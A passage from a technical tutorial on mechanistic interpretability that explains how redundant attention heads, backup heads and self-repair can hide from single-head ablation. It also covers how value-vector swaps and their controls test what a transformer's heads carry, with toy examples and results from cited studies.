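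Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a similar result for activation patching. They measure how much the effect of patching one component depends on what reaches the output by other paths, and show that this dependence disappears when the later computation only adds the two effects. They also tested 129 programs that researchers had compiled into transformer weights as benchmarks for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the dependence was effectively zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A method that examines one head at a time could therefore do well on such benchmarks and still miss redundant heads in trained models.

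A positive interaction suggests that components can stand in for each other, but interactions can also be negative, which suggests that the components depend on each other. In the version of the small model where H0 only determines which cell H1 reads, the margin on A B B A with a pointer to cell 3 is 3. It falls to 0 if either head or both are removed. The two heads form a chain, so removing both lowers the margin no more than removing one, and the interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3.

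In trained models, the interaction can account for nearly all of an effect. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports that ablating two rows of MLP weights together in DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA sequences, raised the loss by 2.04. The interaction accounted for 2.01 of that increase, and the two single effects added up to only 0.03. When the rows were partially suppressed, the interaction shrank to 0.05, so an experiment that used only partial suppression could easily have missed it.

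Testing every pair may not be enough either. Suppose the small model had a third head that also added +3 or −3. Accuracy would stay at 100% if we removed any one or two heads, and would fall to 50% only if we removed all three. Every single-head effect and every pairwise interaction would be zero, and the whole 50-point drop would be a three-way interaction.

### Saturated metrics, parallel routes and backups

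In the original small model, accuracy is saturated. It stays at 100% even when removing a head lowers the margin, so the head's effect is visible only in the margin. But in two other versions of the model, removing a single head can leave even the margin unchanged, although that head matters.

In the first version, both heads work as before, but an MLP after them turns any positive logit difference into +6 and any negative one into −6. The heads are always active in parallel, and either one alone is enough for the MLP's output to have the right sign.

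In the second version, H0 contributes +6 or −6 and H1 is a backup. If H0 has already written the named cell's letter into the residual stream, H1 attends to the pointer's own position, where the value is zero. Otherwise, H1 attends to the named cell. H1 therefore contributes nothing in the intact model, but +6 or −6 once H0's output is removed.

| Version of the model | Margin, intact | Without H0 | Without H1 | Without both | Interaction |
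|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Parallel routes with an MLP | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Backup | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The parallel routes and the backup give identical ablation results. To tell them apart, a researcher can ablate H0 while holding H1's output at its value from the intact run. With parallel routes, H1 still supplies its usual +3 or −3, and the margin stays at 6. With a backup, H1's output is held at zero, so it cannot compensate for the loss of H0, and the margin falls to 0.

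Normalisation can also hide part of a head's effect, even if the other heads behave as before. Suppose the residual stream has a component of 6 in the direction that separates A from B and 8 in a perpendicular direction, so its length is 10. A final normalisation step always rescales the stream to length 10. Removing H0 reduces the first component to 3 and the length to about 8.54, so normalisation scales the stream up by a factor of 1.17. The margin therefore falls to about 3.5 instead of 3.

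A backup is especially hard to find because it looks useless in the intact model. H1 in the backup version contributes nothing to any answer, and removing it changes nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, in the output's sensitivity to it and in the effect of removing it. No score based on those three measurements can distinguish the two, so the researcher has to damage the model first.

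### Backup heads and self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) first described backup heads. In its task, which Li and Janson later used, GPT-2 small must name which of two people received an object. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads do this when the name movers are removed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the original researchers found these backups only by ablating combinations of heads, guided by a hypothesis about what the heads did.

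Gong and colleagues found that removing all three name movers lowered the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together had an effect 1.9 times as large as the sum of their separate effects.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) later found similar compensation in *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model at a time, another layer would compensate. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, so it cannot be due only to dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network.

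*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to ordinary text and several model families. It measures self-repair by comparing what a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how far that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 3 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 1, the rest of the model has made up the other 2. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. Each head's average covers only the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest, so the results describe the cases with the most to repair rather than typical tokens.

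Backup heads are not the only source of self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that normally lower the right name's logit. When the name movers are removed, these two heads attend less to the names and so lower that logit less. Backup heads instead attend more to the names.

Pairwise tests also cannot fully describe how the different groups of heads interact. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports ablations of the name movers, the backups and the opposing heads in every combination. Beyond the effects of each group and each pair of groups, there was a three-way interaction of 0.32 logits under mean ablation and 0.60 under zero ablation. The choice of replacement therefore affects how redundant a circuit appears, as well as how important each head appears.

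To find backups systematically, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They tested the method on the name task by removing the three name movers and checking whether the eight known backups ranked highest. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best ranking based only on the intact model, and 76% for a ranking based on the same kind of measurement taken only after the removal. Identifying a backup requires comparing the two states because a head that is important after the removal may also have been important before it.

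The researchers also checked whether any damage would have exposed the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets instead gave an average score of 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. Finally, they removed the name movers while holding the heads that the method had identified at their intact outputs, and the margin fell sharply. In the small model, this happens with a backup but not with parallel routes, so these heads do respond to the damage.

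The method has to start from heads that the researcher already knows about, which was easy in the name task because the 2022 study had identified the name movers. A simpler measurement, the change in how much each head adds directly to the right name's logit, found the backups slightly more reliably (97%), but it requires knowing in advance which two answers to compare.

### Ablating heads in groups

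Xu also removed, one at a time, the four layer-0 heads that help a model retrieve a code word. Accuracy fell by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, a total of 36.6. Removing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points, 32.6 more than the sum of the single effects. Three of the four heads would have seemed fairly unimportant in a search that tested heads one at a time.

Some of this interaction could come from saturation, because the score is accuracy. The model's loss on ordinary text, which doesn't saturate in this way, shows the same pattern on a much smaller scale. Ablating the four heads one at a time raised the loss by a total of 0.068, and ablating them together raised it by 0.117. But this loss mostly measures other abilities, so it doesn't establish how the heads share the retrieval task.

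Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested much larger groups of heads in six language models. The models had to copy 128 random tokens that were repeated exactly within each prompt. Wang measured how much lower a model's loss was on the repeat than on the first block, and what share of this advantage disappeared after mean ablation. In each model, Wang ablated the five heads whose attention looked most like induction, and also a larger group chosen by using the model's weights to find heads whose outputs line up with what other heads in the group read.

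| Model | Heads in the group | Five induction heads | Whole group | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
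| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Removing the five induction heads cut the copying advantage by between 3.6% and 63.7%, while removing the whole group cut it by between 86.2% and 108.5%. A figure above 100% means the model predicted the repeat worse than the first block. A researcher who ablated only the five heads in GPT-2 medium might have concluded that induction heads hardly matter for copying.

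The controls are weaker for some models than for others. In Pythia 2.8B, the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Those layers had too few other heads for a matched control, so Wang filled the gaps from the group itself. Half of the control (222 heads) came from the group, so its 90.5% effect is little evidence either way about whether the group is special. The control drawn from outside the group had an effect of only 2.9%, but it wasn't matched by layer, so differences between layers could explain part of the contrast.

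In GPT-Neo, removing the layer-matched control destroyed 97.1% of the advantage, even though only 2 of the control's 32 heads came from the group. Almost any large ablation seems to break copying in this model, so Wang rightly treats this result as a caveat rather than as evidence. In GPT-2 large, removing the group also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which suggests general damage. GPT-2 small and medium provide the clearest evidence, because both controls had very little effect in those models.

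Wang attributes the small effects of removing the five heads in the larger GPT-2 models to compensation by other heads. But a model may have more than five heads that copy, all of them active before any are removed. The ablation results alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but holding the remaining heads at their outputs from the intact model would.

A breakdown of the GPT-2 small group shows both positive and negative interactions in the same circuit. One head in the group attends to the preceding token. Removing it alone reduced the copying advantage by 1.9%, and removing the 24 other heads that were not induction heads reduced it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 reduced it by 72.9%, which is 57.5 percentage points more than the two separate reductions combined. The preceding-token head and some of the other 24 can apparently compensate for each other's removal.

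The five induction heads interact with these 25 in the opposite way. Removing each set separately destroyed 60.8% and 72.9%, which add up to 133.7%, but removing all 30 heads destroyed only 94.7%. This would be expected if some of the 25 supply information that the induction heads need, since removing either set would interrupt the same sequence of computation. Wang describes the non-additivity as a sign of redundancy, which fits the first result better than the second.

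### Spread out or redundant?

When removing any single head has only a small effect, the heads may be redundant, or the behaviour may be spread over many heads that each contribute a little. For example, if 30 heads each added 0.2 to a margin of 6, with no interaction between them, removing any one would lower the margin by only 0.2, and removing all 30 would lower it by 6.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, report results that could easily be mistaken for redundancy. They studied a model with 421 million parameters that chooses between answer options, each with a short name and a description. When they moved the names to the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of the model still chose the option with the correct name on 66.9% of 320 questions. They then blocked attention from the marker token, where the model scores an option, to that option's name. Doing this in layers 14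 to 17 reduced that rate to 16.2% but barely changed accuracy with the original names.

No single layer reproduced the four-layer effect, and Khan and colleagues conclude that the model reads the name "redundantly" across several layers. Their results support this only weakly. Blocking all four layers lowered the shortcut rate by 50.7 points, while blocking layer 16 alone lowered it by 41.2 and blocking layer 17 alone lowered it by at least 5. Those two effects add up to at least 46.2 points, so the layers' effects seem mostly additive, with layer 16 contributing the most.

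The effect was much more spread out among heads. No single head lowered the shortcut rate by more than 8.8 points. Khan and colleagues ranked all 448 heads by the effect of mean-ablating each one, then removed the top-ranked heads in groups and tested them on two kinds of question that they had not used for the ranking:

| What the researchers changed | Name shortcut | Accuracy with original names |
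|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Ablated the top 10 heads | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Ablated the top 40 heads | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Ablated 40 random heads | 70.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablated the top 80 heads | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| Blocked attention to names in layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |

Even removing 80 heads was less effective than blocking the connections, and it more than halved the model's accuracy across all 320 questions. Ablating a head removes everything it does, including work unrelated to names, whereas the block removes one kind of reading from every head in four layers. The ranking may also have missed useful heads, because it scored each head in an otherwise intact model. A head with a good substitute would have ranked low even if it read the names.

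### Choosing which combinations to test

The most thorough remedy is to ablate every combination of heads. With *n* heads there are $2^n$ combinations, including the intact model, of which $n(n-1)/2$ are pairs.

| Heads in the model | Single ablations | Pairs | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 256 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 65,536 |
| 144 | 144 | 10,296 | about $2 \times 10^{43}$ |

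A transformer with two layers of eight heads has 16 heads. If each test took a tenth of a second, a researcher could test every combination of them in under two hours and calculate interactions of every order. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing every pair is feasible but testing every combination is impossible. If the researcher already knows one set of important heads, Gong and colleagues' method needs only two measurements for each remaining head, plus two shared ones.

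**Greedy removal** is a faster way to look for a small group of heads that can do the task. The researcher removes the head whose removal lowers the score least, measures all the remaining heads again, and repeats until the score falls too far. The heads must be measured again each time because removing one can make another indispensable. For 144 heads, removing them all this way takes 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 measurements, about as many as testing every pair.

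The order of removal can change the result. Suppose three heads add 4, 2 and 2 to the margin, and the researcher wants to keep it at 3 or above. Removing the two weaker heads leaves one head and a margin of 4. Removing the strongest head first leaves two heads, also with a margin of 4. Both circuits are sufficient and neither contains a spare head, but they have no heads in common. In the original small model, H0 and H1 are tied, so a rule of always removing the least harmful head does not determine which of them to remove first.

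Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the single-head approach to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. Kadem and Zheng warn that a common test of explanations, which checks that removing "unimportant" components does little harm, assumes that components have independent effects. If two components do the same job, removing either one alone does little harm, so both look unimportant even though removing them together would do more.

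**Leave-one-in ablation** approaches the problem from the other end. The researcher ablates every head except one and measures how far the score rises above the level with no attention at all. In the original small model, H0 alone raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, even though removing it from the intact model costs nothing. Comparing these two effects gives the interaction directly:

$$(E_{01} - E_1) - E_0 = I_{01}$$

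The term in brackets is what H0 adds when H1 is missing, and $E_0$ is what it adds when H1 is present. With more heads, the same subtraction gives a head's total interaction with all the others. Doing this for every head in GPT-2 small takes 290 measurements, two for each head plus one each for the intact and fully ablated models. A total of zero doesn't show that a head has no interactions, because positive and negative ones can cancel.

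Leaving in only one head can also miss heads that matter. When H0 only determines where H1 attends, neither head can do anything alone, so both appear useless. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this in GPT-2 when they restored single heads in a run on a corrupted prompt. Heads that detect repeated names or record the preceding token scored close to zero, because they help only when other heads are working. Across the heads of GPT-2 medium, the ranking from restoring heads had a correlation of 0.15 with the ranking from corrupting them one at a time. On a grammar task where the two prompts in each pair were almost identical, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996. A large disagreement between the two rankings suggests that single-head scores depend heavily on what else is active.

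With **learned gates**, researchers don't have to choose combinations of heads by hand. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by an adjustable gate between 0, which is equivalent to zero ablation, and 1, which leaves the head intact. They freeze the model's weights and train all the gates together to maximize the probability of the correct text. Starting from that solution, they fit the gates twice more, once with a slight pressure to keep heads and once with a slight pressure to remove them.

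A head probably helps with the task if its gate stays open under pressure to remove the head, and probably interferes if its gate stays closed under pressure to keep it. If the gate follows the pressure in both cases, the head is irrelevant, at least given the settings of the other gates. The method uses only one adjustable number per head and takes minutes, even on models with billions of parameters.

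Redundancy makes the answer ambiguous here too. With gates $g_0$ and $g_1$, the margin in the original small model is $3g_0 + 3g_1$. Closing only H0 gives the same margin as closing only H1, so the data provide no reason to prefer either head. One fit might label H1 as helpful and H0 as irrelevant, and another might do the opposite.

Nam and colleagues saw large differences of this kind when they repeated the fitting ten times on four Llama 3 models. On grammar tasks, between 68% and 73% of heads counted as helpful in at least one fit, but no more than 1.5% did in all ten. On mathematics problems, between 18% and 38% counted as helpful every time. They conclude that the models contain several sufficient circuits with little overlap. Noise in the fitting could also contribute, since it would increase the number of heads that count as helpful at least once and reduce the number that always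 do. Nam and colleagues advise fitting the gates several times, because a head that looks irrelevant in one fit may matter in another.

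## What does swapping one value vector in the first layer test?

A value swap changes only the value vector at one position, replacing it with the one a donor token would produce there, so any change in the head's output comes from the content of that vector. This is a narrower test than ablation, which can show that a model needs a head, but not which earlier position supplied the information or what the information was.

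### The change in the head's output

A head's output at position *i* is the sum of $A_{ij} v_j W_O$ over the positions it reads. If $v'_k$ replaces $v_k$, every other term in the sum stays the same, and the output changes by

$$\Delta h_i = A_{ik}\,(v'_k - v_k)\,W_O$$

Swapping a value vector measures the combined effect of attention weight and content. Suppose the small model receives A B B A with a pointer to cell 3, and the donor token is A. H0 gives cell 3 a weight of 1, and the cell's value is −3 for B and +3 for A, so the swap changes H0's contribution by 1 × (3 − (−3)) = 6.

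The final answer also depends on the rest of the model. The swap raises H0's contribution to logit(A) − logit(B) from −3 to +3, but H1 still reads the real B and contributes −3, so the total difference rises from −6 to 0. With H1 mean-ablated, the same swap raises the difference from −3 to +3, and the model answers A.

### Why the first layer is special

In any layer, a value swap leaves that layer's attention weights unchanged. What makes layer 0 special is the donor. The stream entering layer 0 contains only the token and position embeddings, so if $t_k$ is the original token and $t'$ the donor,

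$$v_k = (e(t_k) + p_k)\,W_V \qquad v'_k = (e(t') + p_k)\,W_V$$

The position embedding cancels when we subtract one from the other, which leaves

$$\Delta h_i = A_{ik}\,\big(e(t') - e(t_k)\big)\,W_V W_O$$

Many models normalise the stream before attention, which complicates the formula slightly, but the value still depends only on the token and its position. The donor value therefore carries no context, and a researcher can compute it from the model's weights and the chosen token without a donor text.

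In a later layer, the value at position *k* can also contain information that earlier heads wrote there. The layer-0 value of "bank" is the same in a text about rivers as in one about loans, if the word is at the same position. By the fifth layer the two values may differ, so a swap there could transfer information about the donor text's topic along with the word.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, trained small language models with and without this context in their value vectors. The loss rose from 0.854 to 0.872 bits per byte when all 12 layers had to use the first layer's values, but fell slightly, to 0.845, when only the last four layers took their values from the token embeddings. Context in the values therefore seems to matter mainly in the earlier and middle layers, although part of the rise to 0.872 may come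 from making every layer share the same values.

Because a first-layer value vector lacks context, swapping it can show that a head passes on which token is at position *k*, but not whether the head passes on something the model has worked out from several tokens.

### Carrying out a swap

1. Choose an input, a position *k*, and a donor token that would make a different answer correct if it stood at *k*.
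2. Run the model on the original input and on a copy with the donor token at *k*. Keep the pair only if the model answers both correctly.
3. Save the layer-0 value vector at *k* from the copy.
4. Run the original input again. Once layer 0 has computed its queries, keys and values, replace the value at *k* with the saved one, and let everything after that run as usual.
5. Record whether the model gives the original answer, the donor's answer or some other answer, and how far the logits moved.

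*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is a software library for experiments of this kind. The user specifies a base input, a source input and the location of the vector to exchange.

The researcher has to decide whether to swap the value in one head or in all of them, because a single head may carry only part of the information. In the early layer that *Inside the LLM Word Factory* examines, patching one head's output closed 17% of the gap between two inputs. Patching two other heads together closed 7% on their own, and patching all three closed 39%. Swapping the value in every layer-0 head tests everything the layer reads from that position, while swapping it in one head at a time shows how the effect is divided among the heads.

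Some models don't store a separate value vector for each head. In Qwen3-4B, the 32 heads in each layer share eight sets of keys and values, so overwriting one stored value vector changes what four heads read.

The researcher also chooses which reading positions the change affects. Overwriting $v_k$ affects every position that reads *k*, including *k* itself. To restrict the swap to one head at one reading position *i*, the researcher can leave $v_k$ alone and add $A_{ik}(v'_k - v_k)$ to that head's weighted average at *i*, before the output projection. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study how a model that takes both images and text as input selects which part of an image to describe.

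### How a value swap differs from other edits

An alternative is to edit the token itself, as in Towell's bit-flip test. A token enters the model only through its embedding, so editing it is the same as replacing the whole layer-0 input at that position. The table below compares this edit with narrower interventions on cell 3 when the small model receives A B B A with a pointer to that cell.

| What changes from B to A at cell 3 | H0 adds | H1 adds | logit(A) − logit(B) | What stays as it was |
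|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token, or the whole layer-0 input | +3 | +3 | +6 | The tokens in the other cells |
| Keys and values in layer 0 | +3 | −3 | 0 | The cell's own query and its embedding in the stream |
| Values in layer 0 | +3 | −3 | 0 | The same, and all attention weights in layer 0 |
| The stream entering layer 1 | −3 | +3 | 0 | Everything layer 0 has already read |
| Values in layer 1 | −3 | +3 | 0 | The same, and all attention weights in layer 1 |

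Only the token edit reaches both heads. It shows that the answer depends on the cell, but not how the information gets from the cell to the output.

Swapping the keys makes no difference here because the small model's attention depends only on a cell's position. In trained models, attention often depends on content as well. If new keys change the attention weights from $A_{ij}$ to $A'_{ij}$, the change in the head's output has two parts:

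$$\Delta h_i = A_{ik}(v'_k - v_k)W_O + \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,v'_j W_O$$

$v'_j$ equals $v_j$ except at $j = k$. The first part is the effect of the value swap, and the second is the effect of attending differently. Suppose H0 gives the named cell all its weight when the cell holds B, but only half when it holds A, with the other half going to a start token whose value is zero. If the cell holds B, swapping in A's value alone changes H0's contribution from −3 to +3. Swapping in A's key as well changes it only to +1.5, because the cell then gets only half the weight.

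In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) patched keys and values separately in language models that learn made-up labels from examples. Each prompt listed sentences with labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the model had to label a new sentence. Exchanging the two labels throughout the prompt changed Qwen3-4B's margin by −7.18 nats. Patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of that change. In the eight most selective heads, patching the values changed the margin by −2.16 nats, while patching the keys changed it by +0.56 nats, the opposite direction from exchanging the labels.

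When Gao and Gao instead replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, the margin changed by −2.87 nats. Patching the keys at the label token in the same layers accounted for −2.35 nats of this change. Middle-layer heads had stored each sentence's class at the label that followed it, and later heads used this information to select which labels to read. A first-layer swap at the label could have shown that the label's identity mattered, but it would not have detected the role of the sentence's class, because that information isn't at the label yet in layer 0.

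### Following the donor

A changed answer does not by itself show that the swapped vector carried the donor's content. Almost any sufficiently large disturbance can make a model wrong. If the vector carries the content, the model should give the answer that would be correct if the donor token were really there. The follow rate measures how often this happens:

$$\text{follow rate} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the model gives the donor's answer}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

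The follow rate is the share of swaps after which the model gives the donor's answer. It should be reported with the share after which the model keeps its original answer. In the remaining swaps, the model gives some other answer, so the swap disrupted it without making it follow the donor. If the model follows the donor in 70 of 100 swaps, keeps its answer in 20 and gives some other answer in 10, the follow rate is 70%.

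When there are only two possible answers, every wrong answer is the donor's, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the swap made the model follow the donor or only disrupted it. A swap that reduced the small model to guessing would still have a follow rate of about 50%. With ten equally likely answers, guessing would match the donor only about 10% of the time, so tasks with many possible answers give much clearer evidence of following.

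Gandikota and colleagues designed their task so that transferring different kinds of information would lead to different answers. Each image was a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the model had to name the letter inside a given shape. The researchers patched in activations from a donor run, which used a different image and question. If a patch transferred only the location of the answer, the model should name the letter at that location in its own image. If it transferred what the heads read from the image, the model should name the donor image's letter from the panel the model was already reading.

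A group of 32 heads near the end of the model produced either answer, depending on what the researchers patched. Patching the heads' queries, which determine which positions they attend to, gave the first answer in 74.0% of cases. Patching the values they read from the image gave the second answer in 93.7%. Recording only whether the model was wrong would have hidden this difference.

The follow rate has the same weakness as accuracy, since it misses changes that are too small to alter the answer. The logits provide a continuous version. If *d* is the donor's answer's logit minus the original answer's logit, the shift as a share of the full token edit is

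$$\frac{d_{\text{swap}} - d_{\text{original}}}{d_{\text{edited token}} - d_{\text{original}}}$$

For H0 in the intact small model, this is (0 − (−6)) / (6 − (−6)), or one half. So H0 carries half the effect of changing the cell, although swapping its value produces only a tie.

### Controls for a value swap

| Control | What the researcher inserts | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-swap | The value of the same token at the same position, taken from another input | No change, apart from rounding |
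| Wrong position | A donor's value at a position that should not affect the answer | The original answer |
| Same-answer donor | The value of a different token that would leave the correct answer unchanged | The original answer |
| Norm-matched random vector | The original value plus a random vector as long as $v'_k - v_k$ | No tendency towards the donor's answer |

The self-swap checks the code by replacing a value vector with one that should be identical. If the output changes by more than rounding error, the code has probably taken a vector from the wrong layer or position. In layer 0, the replacement can come from a completely different text, as long as the same token is at the same position, because the value contains no context. In later layers, the two texts must be identical up to that position.

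The wrong-position control tests whether the effect is specific to *k*. When the small model's pointer points to cell 3, swapping the value at cell 1 has no effect because H0 gives cell 1 no weight. If swapping values at irrelevant positions changes a trained model's answer about as often as swapping the value at *k*, the effect at *k* is not evidence that the model looks up that position.

A donor with the same answer tests whether the model responds to the relevant content or to any change of token. When Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, the margin changed by only 0.08 nats, compared with 2.87 nats for a sentence of the other class.

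In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) studied small transformers that filled in missing tokens in a grid containing simple objects. They swapped parts of the residual stream so that the model would treat a missing token as part of object B instead of object A. To check that they weren't just transferring the answer, they repeated the test with an average over many of object B's tokens, which didn't identify any single token. The effect was only slightly weaker.

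Ferry and colleagues also show why random controls are needed even when the output follows the donor. In two examples, exchanging 10 to 20 carefully chosen units out of 64 was enough to make the model give the donor's answer. Exchanging randomly chosen units had the same effect, but it took about 40 units on average. Replacing most of a vector with the donor's will transfer the donor's content no matter how the units are chosen.

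For a value swap, the random vector should match the length of the difference, $v'_k - v_k$, not the length of the donor value. If the original value is (10, 3) and the donor's is (10, −3), the swap moves the vector by 6. Replacing the original with a perpendicular vector of the donor's length would move it by about 14.8, so the control would be far more disruptive than the swap. It's better still to match the lengths after multiplying by the output matrix $W_O$, because it can stretch some directions more than others.

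### Value swaps in a 2023 study of pronouns

In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) used value swaps to study how a language model determines what a pronoun refers to. Their sentences came in pairs such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available", where changing one word changes the referent of "he" from Paul to George.

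They masked the pronoun and measured how strongly ALBERT preferred one name over the other. They then exchanged queries, keys, values or complete head outputs between the two sentences. Both sentences had the same number of tokens, so each vector had a counterpart at the same position. In ALBERT, each position can attend to both earlier and later positions, so the representation at the pronoun can depend on a word that comes after it.

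Swapping the value at the changed word had a clear effect in one head in the seventh of the model's 12 layers and another in the eleventh. The researchers combined these results with those from swaps at other positions to trace a route from the changed word, through other parts of the sentence, to the two names and then to the pronoun. Of ALBERT's 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer at one kind of position.

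As a control, the study swapped whole layer vectors between sentences with the same answer. For example, replacing "available" with "accessible" leaves the meaning of the pronoun unchanged. These swaps had no significant effect. The study did not report this control for value vectors separately.

The values in these layers could already contain context, so the swaps don't show that the heads passed on only the identity of the changed word. The score measured how far the model's preference shifted, so a weakened preference counted as an effect, as did a switch to the other name. The main analysis used only the 58 of 200 sentence pairs for which the model got both versions right with either kind of clue (meaning or grammar). Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that swapping one component at a time can miss redundant heads.

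### *Represented Is Not Computed*

Swaps can also test whether a model uses information that researchers have found inside it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input gave a number *N* from 0 to 999, a base *B* from 2 to 30 and a digit position *D*, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

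$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so in base 16 the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. The models gave each answer as two decimal digits and were right 99.8% of the time on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in the training data.

The formula suggests a procedure: calculate $B^D$, divide *N* by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by *B*. The researchers looked for these intermediate results with linear probes, which estimate a quantity from the model's internal vectors. At the position of the digit *D*, the probes recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in $N/B^D$. Many of these quantities were easy to recover before training, which is a reason to doubt that they were steps in a learned procedure.

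#### Blocking attention to the digit position

*D* was the last item in the prompt, after *N* and *B*, so its position could contain information about all three. The researchers first prevented the output positions from attending to it in selected layers, with these results:

| Layers in which the outputs could not read the position of *D* | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.1% |
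| 0 to 2 | 55.9% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.8% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.0% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.1% |
| All | 32.1% |

The 32.1% that remained with every layer blocked is probably close to what the models could get by guessing. For most numbers and bases, one question asked about the position just beyond the highest digit, where the answer is always 00. In bases of 10 and above, these made up at least a quarter of all questions.

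Blocking layer 0 alone had no effect, and leaving only layer 0 open raised accuracy by just 3 points over blocking every layer. A first-layer value swap would therefore probably have had little effect on these models, even though the answer depends on *D*. A null result in the first layer does not show that a position is irrelevant, because later layers may attend to it.

#### Replacing keys and values

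The researchers then replaced the keys and values that the output positions read at the position of *D* with those from a donor input, leaving the residual stream there unchanged. They compared the new output with the correct answers for the source (the input being tested) and the donor. These two answers always differed.

| Donor differs from the source in | Layers patched | Matches source answer | Matches donor answer |
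|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 1 | 25.1% | 67.6% |
| *D* | All | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| *N* | All | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| *B* | All | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The layer-1 result is good evidence that this layer carries much of the information about *D*. The output matched neither answer in about 7% of cases, so most of the changed answers followed the donor. The follow rate ranged from 42.7% to 81.1% across the three models.

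The 99.8% for patching every layer is much less informative, because the patch had to work however the models solved the task. Gao and Gao prove that if two inputs differ only at certain positions, replacing the keys and values read from those positions in every layer must reproduce the donor's output in any transformer. The output position starts with the same embedding in both runs and reads the same keys and values at each layer as in the donor run, so its residual stream stays identical to the donor's. This applies to Darade and Thorat's first answer digit, and to the second as long as the patch stays in place at the position that produced the first. The result does confirm that the code works.

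Changing *N* or *B* in the donor never changed the answer, though it could have if the output positions read $N/B^D$ from the position of *D*. A layer-0 swap could not have tested this, because the value at the position of *D* in layer 0 does not depend on *N* or *B*.

Darade and Thorat conclude that the intermediate results are present at the position of *D*, but that the outputs don't get them from there. A search for a smaller circuit supports this. The circuits it found kept about 28% of the possible connections between positions and still reached 93.4% accuracy. In these circuits, *N*, *B* and *D* mostly travelled to the output by separate routes.

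The conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers acknowledge that the output positions might still calculate the same quantities themselves after receiving the three inputs. A patch might also have reduced the margin without changing any answers, so looking at exact answers could miss a weaker use of the information. Because the researchers exchanged keys and values together, the layer-1 result doesn't show how much of the effect came from changed content and how much from changed attention.

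Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between probes and interventions in a simpler task, in which Pythia-6.9B predicted "he" or "she" after a name. A probe could recover the gender almost perfectly from nearly every layer and position they tested, but interventions changed the pronoun at far fewer.

### What a successful swap leaves unanswered

If a first-layer swap passes its controls and the output changes to match the donor, the chosen heads carry the identity of the token from position *k*, and that information can change the answer on the inputs tested. The swap does not show why the heads attend to position *k*, because it keeps the attention weights fixed.

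For example, suppose one version of H0 reads whichever cell the pointer specifies and another always reads cell 3. When the pointer is set to cell 3, swapping B for A there changes either version's contribution by 6. To distinguish them, the researcher has to repeat the swap at cell 3 with the pointer set to other cells. The swap then changes only the fixed version's contribution, again by 6.

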